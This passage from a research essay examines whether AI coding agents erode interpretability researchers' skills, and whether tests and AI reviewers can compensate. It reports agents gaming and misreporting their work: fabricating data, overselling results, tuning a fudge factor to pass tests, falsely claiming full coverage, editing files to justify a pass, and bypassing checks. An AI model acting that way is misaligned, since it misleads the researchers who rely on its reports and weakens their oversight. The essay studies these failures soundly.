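Research on relearning partly supports the first of these replies, but people would have to realise that they needed the skill again. The objection about getting rusty doesn't resolve the paradox of supervision, which holds as long as agents keep making mistakes that people have to catch. Charts matter more in interpretability than in most software. Gupta and colleagues, for example, began to suspect a fault in ROME when they saw a separate cluster of huge updates.

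The study also suggests that employees consult each other less, a loss that individuals might not notice. One employee now took 80–90% of their questions to Claude. A senior engineer regretted that junior colleagues asked for help less often, but acknowledged that they got better answers and learned faster. Supervisors who no longer code depend on such conversations to judge other people's work.

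Anthropic found 68 respondents through posts in its Slack channels and 64 by messaging 207 people directly, then interviewed the first 53 who replied. People with strong opinions were probably more likely to take part, which could exaggerate the worry about skills. But the respondents weren't anonymous and worked for the company that sells Claude, so they may also have played problems down. The study quotes people on both sides without saying how many held each view, so it shows that some staff were worried but not how common this was. It is also old for this subject. At the time, Claude Code took about 20 actions before it needed human input, and most of the delegation described earlier came after the study, so the staff had had little time to lose skills.

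### Developers who report losing skills

A newer survey gives numbers, but for software developers in general. Jahan, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development*, surveyed 137 professionals in Bangladesh in June 2026 and interviewed 20 of them in September. Survey respondents chose from a list the problems they had experienced because of AI-generated code; 64.2% chose skill degradation and 73.7% chose over-dependence on AI.

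Of the 137 respondents, 88 (64.2%) chose skill degradation, and 88 said that AI had significantly helped them learn new concepts or technologies. At least 39 must therefore have reported both (88 + 88 − 137). The two answers are compatible, because a respondent can learn what a new library does while getting worse at debugging, or may have had a colleague in mind when choosing skill degradation.

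The list itself probably prompted some of these answers. When 109 respondents described in their own words a time AI had caused problems, only 16 (15%) mentioned overreliance or weakened skills. This question was about problems in a software project, so it wouldn't have captured every worry about skills, but the difference from the list answers is large. Jahan and colleagues caution that the responses "do not establish measurable changes in developer ability".

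Their interviews show that developers can feel they have lost control without having lost skill. One developer had generated about 65,000 lines of code in five days and, after two weeks of review, still hadn't had time to look at every file. Another had used AI to build a project with unfamiliar technology and could check how the program behaved but not the code underneath, having never acquired the skill to do so.

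### Why self-reports cannot measure detection

Researchers can count the bugs they caught but not the ones they missed, so they can't calculate their detection rate. Suppose an agent's scripts contain 20 silent bugs every year, and a researcher catches 14 in the first year and 8 in the second. The detection rate has fallen from 70% to 40%, but the researcher sees only that they found 43% fewer bugs, and would naturally conclude that the agent has improved. A loss of skill can therefore make people more satisfied with the code.

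Asking developers about bugs they discovered later doesn't solve this problem, because it leaves out the bugs they never found. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, all but one of 116 developers said they had accepted AI-generated code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug, which suggests that nearly everyone misses some bugs at first. Developers who read the code more carefully reported accepting fewer bugs. The true difference could be even larger, since less careful readers may also be less likely to discover their mistakes later.

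People misjudge even how much AI speeds them up, which they can check by timing their work, whereas researchers have no similar way to see the bugs they have missed. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. METR has reason to doubt such answers, because developers in its early 2025 study overestimated AI's effect on the time they spent on tasks by an average of 40 percentage points. In the new survey, METR's own staff gave lower estimates of how much AI added to the value of their work than any other subgroup, possibly because they knew about the earlier result.

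Questions about what people did are more informative than questions about how well they did it. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 accounts written in the summer of 2025 by researchers who program, mostly at American universities. Each account described one task the researcher had used AI for and how they decided whether the result was acceptable. About 53% mentioned running the code, but only 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% review by another person. Running the code isn't enough to reveal a silent bug. These figures count only the checks that researchers wrote down, and some researchers probably did more.

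The researchers also rated how confident they were in their ability to evaluate the AI's output. These ratings were not reliably associated with the checks they reported. They were more closely related to confidence in the AI and confidence in doing the task alone. A researcher may therefore feel sure of noticing a bug just because they are generally confident and like the tool.

Experienced and inexperienced programmers reported using much the same checks. If experience helps people find silent bugs, it must help mainly through what they notice in the output, which a survey of checking methods can't show.

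### Interpretability research by agents

Goodfire is an interpretability company whose researchers and engineers all use AI tools daily. Its *You and Your Research Agent*, from late 2025, describes agents that made up data when a bug stopped them from producing a result, or presented weak results as "meaningful signal". Other agents mistook bugs for breakthroughs, for example by accepting 100% accuracy at face value.

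According to Goodfire, researchers learn from experience to recognize when a result looks too good to be true. Nobody can describe this "tacit expertise" precisely, Goodfire says, and current models lack it. Polanyi and Collins make a very similar argument. Goodfire's account shows that working interpretability researchers find that argument plausible, though people can be mistaken about how they make their own judgements.

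Goodfire is fairly relaxed about unreviewed results. Its researchers found that unreviewed software can become too complex for people to work on without agents, whereas an unreviewed experiment doesn't prevent anyone from continuing related work. This no longer holds once someone builds on the experiment's result.

faul_sname, a user of the forum LessWrong, tried delegating nearly all of a research project to Claude Opus 4.6. The project was about soft prompts, which are lists of numbers that replace words in a model's input and are adjusted by training to produce some behaviour. The main question was whether a program could break a soft prompt down into a weighted set of ordinary, readable prompts. Claude worked on this for about 36 hours, and faul_sname was present for only a couple of them.

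The agent produced a lot of output, and faul_sname could not be confident in any of it. Much of the work looked solid in the agent's research log, but the agent had often skipped obvious follow-up experiments without mentioning it, and its scripts sometimes only loosely matched their descriptions in the log. Most of the work faul_sname checked had no obvious mistakes, but the surprises were frequent enough to cast doubt on the rest.

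Faul_sname concluded that Claude could not do reasonable research with faul_sname in charge, "because I don't have the skills necessary to evaluate Claude's output". Faul_sname started without those skills and didn't describe gaining and then losing them, so the episode isn't evidence about whether delegation erodes expertise. It does show what research can be like for someone who starts out with agents before learning the subject.

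The missing expertise led to a project that its author, Faul_sname, didn't trust, rather than to a false result. That wasted time but did little harm to the field. Faul_sname knew enough to notice that parts of the code looked suspicious. Someone who knew less might have read only the log and published its conclusions, and we probably wouldn't have a candid account of that.

### A physicist's record of 57 sessions

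Unlike Faul_sname, the supervisor in a case from another field had deep knowledge of the subject. *Physics Is All You Need?* is Nguyen's (2026) record of supervising Claude Code over 12 working days and 57 sessions. The agent wrote about 2,100 lines of code that predict how galaxies cluster. The established program CLASS-PT already did this, so the agent could compare its output with known answers.

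Nguyen documented 15 problems. The agent solved ten alone by comparing its numbers with those from CLASS-PT. It solved two more faster because Nguyen noticed that a result had the wrong size, an error that comparisons of a curve's shape had not revealed. The other three required knowledge of physics, and two of those were part of the same episode.

| Problem | Result of the tests | What solved it |
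|---|---|---|
| Ten errors, mostly in conventions or copied formulas | Clear disagreement with CLASS-PT | The agent's own comparisons |
| Two results of the wrong size | Missed when comparing shapes | Nguyen's sense of the right size |
| Code built on an unsuitable assumption | Errors of 8–86% | Nguyen's explanation of the missing physics |
| A number tuned to fit the tests | All passed | Nguyen's question about its meaning |

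The agent spent 33 sessions on the problem caused by the unsuitable assumption. Sound waves in the early universe left a faint pattern in how galaxies are spaced, and the movement of matter has since blurred it. The agent's code treated this blurring as equal in all directions, but in astronomers' maps it depends on the angle to the line of sight. The agent kept adjusting coefficients, and each change improved one output and made another worse. It defended its design when Nguyen told it in general terms to reconsider the structure of the code, but once Nguyen named the physical effect, it rebuilt the code in one session and the errors fell to about 1–2%.

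Nguyen counts this among the errors that the tests couldn't detect. But the tests had been failing all along, so everyone knew something was wrong. Expertise was needed only to find the cause.

The tuned number is a much better example of a silent bug. Two outputs were still off by 1–2%, so the agent multiplied one term of a formula by a new number and tried values between 0 and 1. A value of 0.27 brought every error below 1%, and all the tests passed. Nguyen then asked whether 0.27 corresponded to anything in the theory or came from CLASS-PT, and it did neither. It only made the output fit at the settings used in the tests, so the predictions would have been wrong for a universe with different properties. The correct repair took three lines and needed no tuned number.

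Nguyen had forbidden such "fudge factors" from the start, but the agent treated 0.27 as a free parameter in an existing formula, so it didn't apply the rule. Someone had to see that the rule applied, which took knowledge of physics and very little programming, much as finding ROME's bug took mathematics.

Interpretability researchers have less to check an agent's work against. Without a program like CLASS-PT, an agent would probably have fixed fewer of the ten routine errors on its own. The question that exposed 0.27 also works only where a theory determines which numbers belong. If an agent multiplies a steering vector by five because five gave the best results, there is no theory to check that number against.

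Nguyen acknowledges that the record covers one project and one supervisor, and that the account of who solved what relies on Nguyen's memory, checked against the agent's logs. Nguyen stepped in only when the agent was stuck, so the record includes no cases in which the expert was wrong and the agent was right.

### Advice to newcomers

Neel Nanda, who replicated Anthropic's autoencoder work, published a guide to entering interpretability research in September 2025. He asks newcomers to understand core techniques such as activation patching, probes and sparse autoencoders well enough to code them on a simple model like GPT-2 small, and to build a small language model from scratch. They may use a language model as a tutor while they work through tutorials, but he advises against copying its code. Shen and Tamkin's Trio experiment gives some support to this advice, because people who had an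 assistant learned less.

Nanda limits this stage to a month and says in the guide that it is a mistake not to make language models a core part of one's coding once research begins. But he advises beginners to use Claude Code only for first drafts and throwaway work, because other tools make it easier to read what the AI wrote. He also says that spotting subtle bugs takes longer to learn than writing and running experiments, because feedback comes more slowly.

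BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, tells participants in a 30-hour project to have AI write all their code. Its *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project* argues that they have too little time to learn both engineering and research, so they should practise choosing experiments and interpreting surprises, which takes many attempts.

However, Nanda and BlueDot both want newcomers to decide which skill they are practising, and both expect AI to write much of the code when the aim is to learn about research rather than programming. BlueDot accepts that there is "a time and a place" for writing every line oneself, and Nanda's month of basics could be that time, so a newcomer could follow Nanda's advice first and BlueDot's afterwards.

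ezyang, in *Read Less, Steer More*, offers a way to combine them. The junior programmers whom this blogger coached found that agents demanded much more skill at reading code than their earlier work had. The advice is to treat the agent as a very fast typist and tell it exactly what to write, since people have little trouble reading code that they specified closely. Beginners should read each edit before accepting it, and those who need to type code in order to think should type it, at least at first.

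Nanda and BlueDot differ most on how to check the code. Nanda recommends reimplementing an important experiment by hand before publishing if AI wrote most of its code. BlueDot suggests asking the same model for a summary of the code and questioning the model until one is confident. Faul_sname's experience is a reason to prefer Nanda's method, because the agent's descriptions didn't always match its scripts. The survey by O'Brien and colleagues is another, because confidence had little to do with the checks people reported.

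Writing the film review script again would force the researcher to decide which token to select. If the two versions gave different results, the researcher would probably find the padding bug. But this takes time and the ability to write the analysis by hand, which someone who has gone through five sprints on BlueDot's plan without doing Nanda's month of basics may lack.

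## Tests and AI reviewers as substitutes for human expertise

A researcher who can't rewrite the film review script by hand could test it instead, or ask a second agent to look for mistakes. If these checks catch enough silent bugs, any loss of the researcher's own ability to catch them matters much less.

### Models built to contain a known mechanism

Most programmers can test their code on a case they have worked out themselves, but interpretability researchers usually can't, because they don't know how models such as GPT-2 work internally. To run a known-answer test, someone first has to build a network whose inner workings are known.

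Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, built 86 of them. Each is a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, and contains one known circuit, a set of components that together carry out a task. They built most of the networks like this:

1. They start from a short program, such as one that calculates what share of the tokens so far are the letter x.
2. An existing tool, Tracr, translates the program into a transformer, so they know which component does what. But most of this transformer's weights are zero, which makes it too unlike a trained network to be a realistic test.
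3. They pair each of its components with one in a second, more ordinary transformer, which also has spare components.
4. They train the second transformer until it does the task in the same way as the first.

The training minimises a loss with three parts:

L = L_output + L_match + w · L_strict

L_output penalises wrong answers. L_match uses activation patching. The code runs both networks on one input, replaces the activations of a paired component with those from another input, and penalises any difference between the two networks' outputs. L_strict makes the same replacement in the spare components and penalises any departure from the correct answer. Its weight, w, depends on the task. Without L_strict, spare components could contribute to the output, and the supposedly known circuit would be wrong.

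To test a method for finding circuits, a researcher runs it on one of these networks and compares the connections it selects with the true ones. On 16 of the networks, ACDC clearly beat Subnetwork Probing (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison, mostly on circuits that people had found by hand, showed no clear difference.

The same networks can expose bugs in a script. Suppose an agent's patching script never writes the copied activations into the second run, so patching any component appears to have no effect. On GPT-2, a researcher could believe that a component doesn't matter, but on an InterpBench network the researcher knows which components do the task, and seeing no effect from patching them would show that the script is wrong.

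Passing the test is weaker evidence. If all the test inputs have the same length, there is no padding, so a script with the padding bug will pass. The networks are also tiny and do only one task each. The team did not test sparse autoencoders on them because the networks have too few features.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues argue that a method that fails on such simple networks won't give faithful results on large ones. That is usually reasonable, but some methods use gradients to estimate a component's importance, and training left these networks with very small gradients. Such a method could fail here and still work on an ordinary model.

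A newer benchmark tests AI agents on the next step, explaining what each component of a circuit does. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) uses 84 circuits with 163 labelled components. Its agent forms a hypothesis about a component and tests it by intervening on the network. The agent produced useful explanations with all four language models tested, though no model was consistently best. The field still has no standard set of such tests. A survey of interpretability, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), lists shared benchmarks with known mechanisms as an open need, and describes it as unsettled whether explanations of a network's mechanisms have an objectively correct answer.

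### Testing the tests

In late 2025, David Bau, an interpretability researcher and co-creator of ROME, tried programming without reading the code. His *Vibe Coding* (2025) describes how Claude Code expanded a web page for exploring fractals from 780 lines to more than 13,600. Bau drew two rules from the experience.

The first rule is to automate tests. Without them, the agent worked for about five minutes and returned a rough solution that Bau had to try out. When it began by writing a good test, it could check its own work and continue for about half an hour. The second rule is to test the tests, because the agent often found solutions that passed them without doing what Bau wanted.

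One way to check the tests is to measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during testing. Claude's first attempt at a coverage tool reported 100%, which Bau knew couldn't be true. Bau told Claude to find out why the figure was wrong. When this became difficult, Claude repeatedly gave up, saying there was nothing to do because coverage was already 100%.

Coverage shows that a line ran, but not that it did the right thing, so even a correct figure of 100% would mean little for a short analysis script. The film review script runs all of its roughly thirty lines every time, including the one that selects padding.

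Bau's own tests were also incomplete. When a reader commented that the page showed only a black screen on a PC, Bau, who used a Mac, replied that the tests hadn't included a PC.

Testing can work very well if people put enough effort into it. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the programmer Dan Luu describes Centaur, a processor design company that did not review code by default. When Luu left in 2013, about 1,000 machines were running tests day and night for some 20 designers and 20 test engineers. Roughly 80% of the machines ran new, randomly generated tests, and the rest repeated old ones. According to Luu, the company shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year, a far better record than any software company Luu has worked for since.

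This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that reading code isn't the only way to make it reliable. However, Luu estimates that testing took 55% of the company's effort.

Random testing requires a way to detect wrong results without working out each answer by hand. A processor's specification defines what every instruction should do. GPT-2 has no such specification, but some properties must hold however it works. For example, a review's activations shouldn't depend on which other reviews are in its batch, apart from rounding differences. A test could process each review once alone and once in a random batch, then compare the saved activations.

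This test would catch the padding bug. A review processed alone needs no padding, so the script selects a real token, but when the review is in a batch with a longer one, the script selects padding. A similar test of the model's output would catch the script that steers only the first text in a batch, because that script steers a text processed alone but not the same text later in a batch. Someone could write these tests without having thought of either bug. The tests would still miss some bugs, such as ROME's mixed keys and the softmax missing from DoLa's evaluation, because these give the same wrong answer whatever the batch.

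### An AI reviewer for interpretability projects

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) tested MechEvalAgent, an AI reviewer built on Claude Code, on interpretability research. MechEvalAgent reads a project's report and code, runs the code, and tries to reproduce the results.

They used 30 projects. In ten, an AI agent had tried to replicate a published finding. In another ten, an agent had investigated an open question, such as how a model recognises sarcasm. The last ten were code repositories by human researchers, including ROME's.

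MechEvalAgent used a pass-or-fail checklist to assess whether each project's conclusions matched its results, whether the code ran and computed what it was supposed to, whether a fresh attempt gave similar results, and whether the findings held for a new model or new data. It reviewed each project three times, and an item that failed in any review counted as a failure. A human expert completed the same checklist for each project.

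| | Found by the human expert | Missed by the human expert |
|---|---|---|
| Found by MechEvalAgent | 67 | 51 |
| Missed by MechEvalAgent | 20 | Unknown |

MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 failures that the experts found (77%) and 51 that they missed, for a total of 118. The method described earlier for estimating how many bugs two reviewers both missed gives about 153 failures overall (87 × 118 / 67), including about 15 that neither the experts nor MechEvalAgent found. The true number is probably higher, since some failures are hard for any reviewer to find.

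The human side of the comparison is weak. The three experts co-wrote the paper, and only one of them judged each project. They also rated their own system, giving MechEvalAgent's assessments an average of more than 4.7 out of 5. Some of the 51 extra failures are also debatable. For instance, MechEvalAgent marked repeated blocks of code as redundant when they ran on different inputs, while the experts usually didn't.

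Running the code made a large difference. The full system agreed with the experts on more than 80% of items. Versions that saw only the report, or saw the code but couldn't run it, agreed on about 45% on average. Random guessing would give about 50% on pass-or-fail items. The weaker versions mostly erred by failing too many items, so a researcher who relied on them would waste time on false alarms.

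However, the 80% agreement is weaker evidence for MechEvalAgent than it sounds. The checklist had about 20 items per project, so if each of the 87 failures was one item, the experts marked only about one item in seven as a failure. A reviewer who passed every item would then also have agreed with the experts more than 80% of the time. The number of failures found is better evidence that MechEvalAgent works.

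Most of these failures, such as crashed code, missing files, and results without error bars, weren't silent bugs. But one closely resembled a silent bug. In a project on how a model completes acronyms, the research agent's code calculated a correlation of 0.66 from only the first 20 examples, with no note of the limit. MechEvalAgent followed the written instructions, used all the examples, and got 0.72. The human expert had noticed nothing wrong. MechEvalAgent could find the discrepancy without any prior sign of a problem because it routinely repeated every experiment.

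In another project, a human expert caught a similar mistake that MechEvalAgent missed. The report presented a neuron's effect of +0.13 as the average over the whole task, but the figure came from translation alone.

MechEvalAgent also made mistakes that a human reviewer probably wouldn't. In early runs, it sometimes edited a project's files against its instructions to justify a pass, or ran altered code when told to run the original. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to the files and monitored them for changes.

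Suppose such a system also caught 77% of silent bugs. If the researcher caught half of the rest, together they would catch about 89%. In the earlier invented example, the researcher with agents needed to catch that share to keep the number of bad results from rising. If the researcher caught only 30% of the rest, the total would be 84%. Eroded expertise would then matter, but much less than it would without the AI reviewer. The 77% assumption is optimistic, since a missing file is easier to notice than a wrongly chosen token.

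### Errors that AI finds, and errors it overlooks

Planted errors measure detection better because the experimenters know how many there are. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into records of AI agents' research and asked an AI auditor to find them. The auditor's F1 score, which combines the share of planted errors it found with the share of its reports that were correct, was 96.5%. In a separate study with human reviewers, the share of findings that matched planted errors was nine times as high for those who could use the auditor as for those who had only the paper and code.

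The auditor also found that the research agent had gained access to the test data while developing a model, so the team went back to an earlier version and repeated the work.

*A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) reports a similar success with code. Automated checks and AI code review together stopped 64 of 65 defects planted in a set of astrophysics tools. In 44 of the 46 cases where the reviewing agent rejected a defective change, it did so because of the planted defect.

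These rates are far higher than those of human code reviewers, but the experimenters could plant only errors they had thought of. In the *DiscoveryAgent* experiment, the errors were in claims, which an auditor can compare with the record of what the agents did. This comparison would work less well for the padding bug if the record, the code and the conclusion all match the description "took the last token".

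AI can also find errors that nobody planted. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from experts in theoretical physics. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, answered 49 correctly. The team first thought several of these answers were wrong, but closer examination showed that the experts' solutions contained subtle errors. In *Infinity Machine* (2026), research agents reported faults in code that their human operator had written, including a checking program that crashed.

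The physicists discovered their errors because someone else had done the same calculation and got a different answer. A researcher could do the same by asking a second agent to write the film review script from the description alone, then comparing the results. This is a lower-effort version of Nanda's advice to reimplement important experiments by hand.

Having a second AI agent check the first one's code works only if the two don't make the same mistake. *PROBE* (2026) tested agents on 20 software projects in which maintainers had later fixed 2,457 bugs. The agents tended to report the same bugs as each other, but not the ones the maintainers had fixed. Some of those reports may describe real bugs that nobody has fixed yet, but a second agent still probably adds less than a second independent reviewer would. Asking the same agent again may add even less, since *Confident and Wrong* (2026)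 describes failures that coding agents repeat consistently and without showing doubt.

The expected answers in known-answer tests can also be wrong. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) audited six physics benchmarks and found flaws in all of them, including incorrect reference solutions. When a script fails a known-answer test, the researcher therefore has to consider whether the fault is in the script or the test.

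Agents do much worse when nobody tells them to look for a problem. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 212 changes to open-source software that each introduced a defect, fixed a median of 88 days later. In 129 cases, the defect produced a wrong result instead of an error message. They gave the original tasks to agents based on eleven models, without mentioning the defects.

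| What the agents had to do | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Complete the original task | 60.7% |
| Complete it and avoid the later defect | 14.8% |
| Fix the defect when told what it was | 91.2% |

The comparison shows that the agents' main difficulty was noticing the problem, since they could usually fix it once they knew about it. Telling the agents to anticipate problems helped some of them, though it often made them do worse on the original task. Popular sets of instructions for code review didn't help. The comparison doesn't show that agents are more careless than people, because every task was one in which a human programmer had made the mistake and the project had accepted the change.

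Agents can also struggle to prove that a bug exists. In *WitnessGym* (2026), they had to write tests that exposed bugs planted in real projects, and this became harder as more of the surrounding code was involved. That may be less of a problem for a short analysis script than for a large program.

### How often agents overstate their success

When an agent tests its own work, the researcher also depends on the agent to report the results accurately. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, from the AI research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, some from a public collection and some from Transluce itself. It measured "overselling", or giving users a materially better impression of the work than the evidence in the session supports.

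Overselling occurred in 34.7% of the public sessions and 5.7% of Transluce's own. Severe cases, which were blatant or had serious consequences, occurred in 1.8% of the public sessions. In 1.9% of them, the agent seriously weakened or bypassed a check on its work without permission.

An AI judge made these classifications, using criteria the team had refined by reading samples. The figures may be too low, because the judge had trouble spotting misleading omissions. They also may not apply to interpretability, since most of the sessions were presumably ordinary programming. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt suggests that such problems are more common on tasks that are very difficult or hard to check, and many interpretability experiments are both.

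On tasks longer than eight hours in METR's test suite, at least 16% of the runs counted as successes turned out on review to be illegitimate. An agent's report that all tests passed is therefore useful evidence, but the researcher should see the test output or run the tests separately.

### Reading the code or improving the checks

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, thinks people should eventually stop reading most of the code. Cherny has published a series of steps for handing more work to agents. In the later steps, when an agent makes a mistake, people ask what information it lacked and how to prevent the mistake next time, instead of whether anyone read the code. They also give the agent ways to check its work from beginning to end. Cherny advises people to make sure these checks can be trusted before moving to the next step, and thinks Anthropic is at step three and moving towards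 step four.

Critics object that this process removes only the errors that the checks can reveal. Suppose a set of scripts contains 20 bugs, and the tests can detect 16 of them. If each round of testing and repair removes half of the remaining detectable bugs, four rounds reduce them from 16 to 1. The four bugs that the tests can't detect will remain no matter how many more rounds are run, but the researcher becomes more confident because the test results keep improving.

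The remaining bugs are also likely to favour the results researchers hope for, since a good score gives them little reason to look for a fault. A scoring bug could make a weak method look good and lead researchers to abandon a better one, and tests that check only whether data flows through the program would still pass.

Cherny's approach partly addresses this, because anyone who finds a bug that the existing checks missed can add a check for it, and every later script benefits. Interpretability researchers probably find such bugs less often than users of a popular product do, so their checks improve more slowly.

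Reading the code can reveal errors the tests miss, but people who read code also miss many bugs, and no one can read everything a team of agents writes. The critics recommend concentrating on the most important code. Bau found that good tests and coverage maps made this easier, because they let a person skip the routine code and look at the unusual 1%. For the film reviews, the important code is the few lines that choose the token, compute the direction and score the new reviews. A researcher could read those lines closely and leave the code that loads the model to tests such as nnterp's.

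### Who knows enough to choose the tests

Centaur did without code review, but it still relied on human expertise. It employed about as many test engineers as designers, and testing was a career in its own right. Luu thinks people who spend twenty years on testing become much better at it than those who spend 5% of their time on it. An interpretability group that relied on tests would also need people who were very good at designing them.

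Agents could write the tests, but someone would have to judge whether they were good enough. Luu reports that people who care about testing rate the tests AI writes by default between worthless and marginally useful. Most people who praised them had done almost no testing before. AI-written programs for random testing often found real bugs within minutes, but they missed basic cases unless a person directed them. If interpretability is similar, researchers who have lost their expertise may be the most satisfied with inadequate tests.

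In the film review example, an agent asked to test the script might assign the positive and negative labels at random and confirm that the two humps disappear. This is a sensible control, but the script would pass it despite the padding bug, because randomly chosen groups have about the same mix of lengths. A researcher would need to know that batching shouldn't affect the activations, and that code often gets this wrong, to ask for the test that compares activations from single reviews with those from batches.

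Once one person has written a test for a hazard, any agent can run it, so not everyone needs to know about the hazard. In the experiment by Patel and colleagues, agents fixed 91.2% of the defects when told about them, so a shared list of known hazards might help a lot. It would be most useful for common operations, such as reading activations or splitting data, and least useful for a new method whose typical mistakes nobody has discovered.

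Knowledge of the subject also helps people choose tests, even if they can't write the code. Nguyen, the physicist who supervised Claude Code, exposed the tuned number by asking what it meant in the theory. Chandra and colleagues found that the best agent solved almost any well-defined physics problem they gave it, but experts still had to decide which problems were worth solving. A researcher who understands language models but no longer programs could ask an agent to multiply the faulty cheerfulness vector by 100, which would expose the bug in GPT-2.

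Luu has tried working without such knowledge, using agents to test software in unfamiliar fields. The tests found real bugs, but Luu describes "flying relatively blind" and expects the tests to have many gaps. Luu's remedy is outside feedback, such as users' support tickets, which reveals what the tests missed. An interpretability group has no such users, but the planted bugs suggested earlier for measuring people's skills could also show how many errors its tests and AI reviewers miss.
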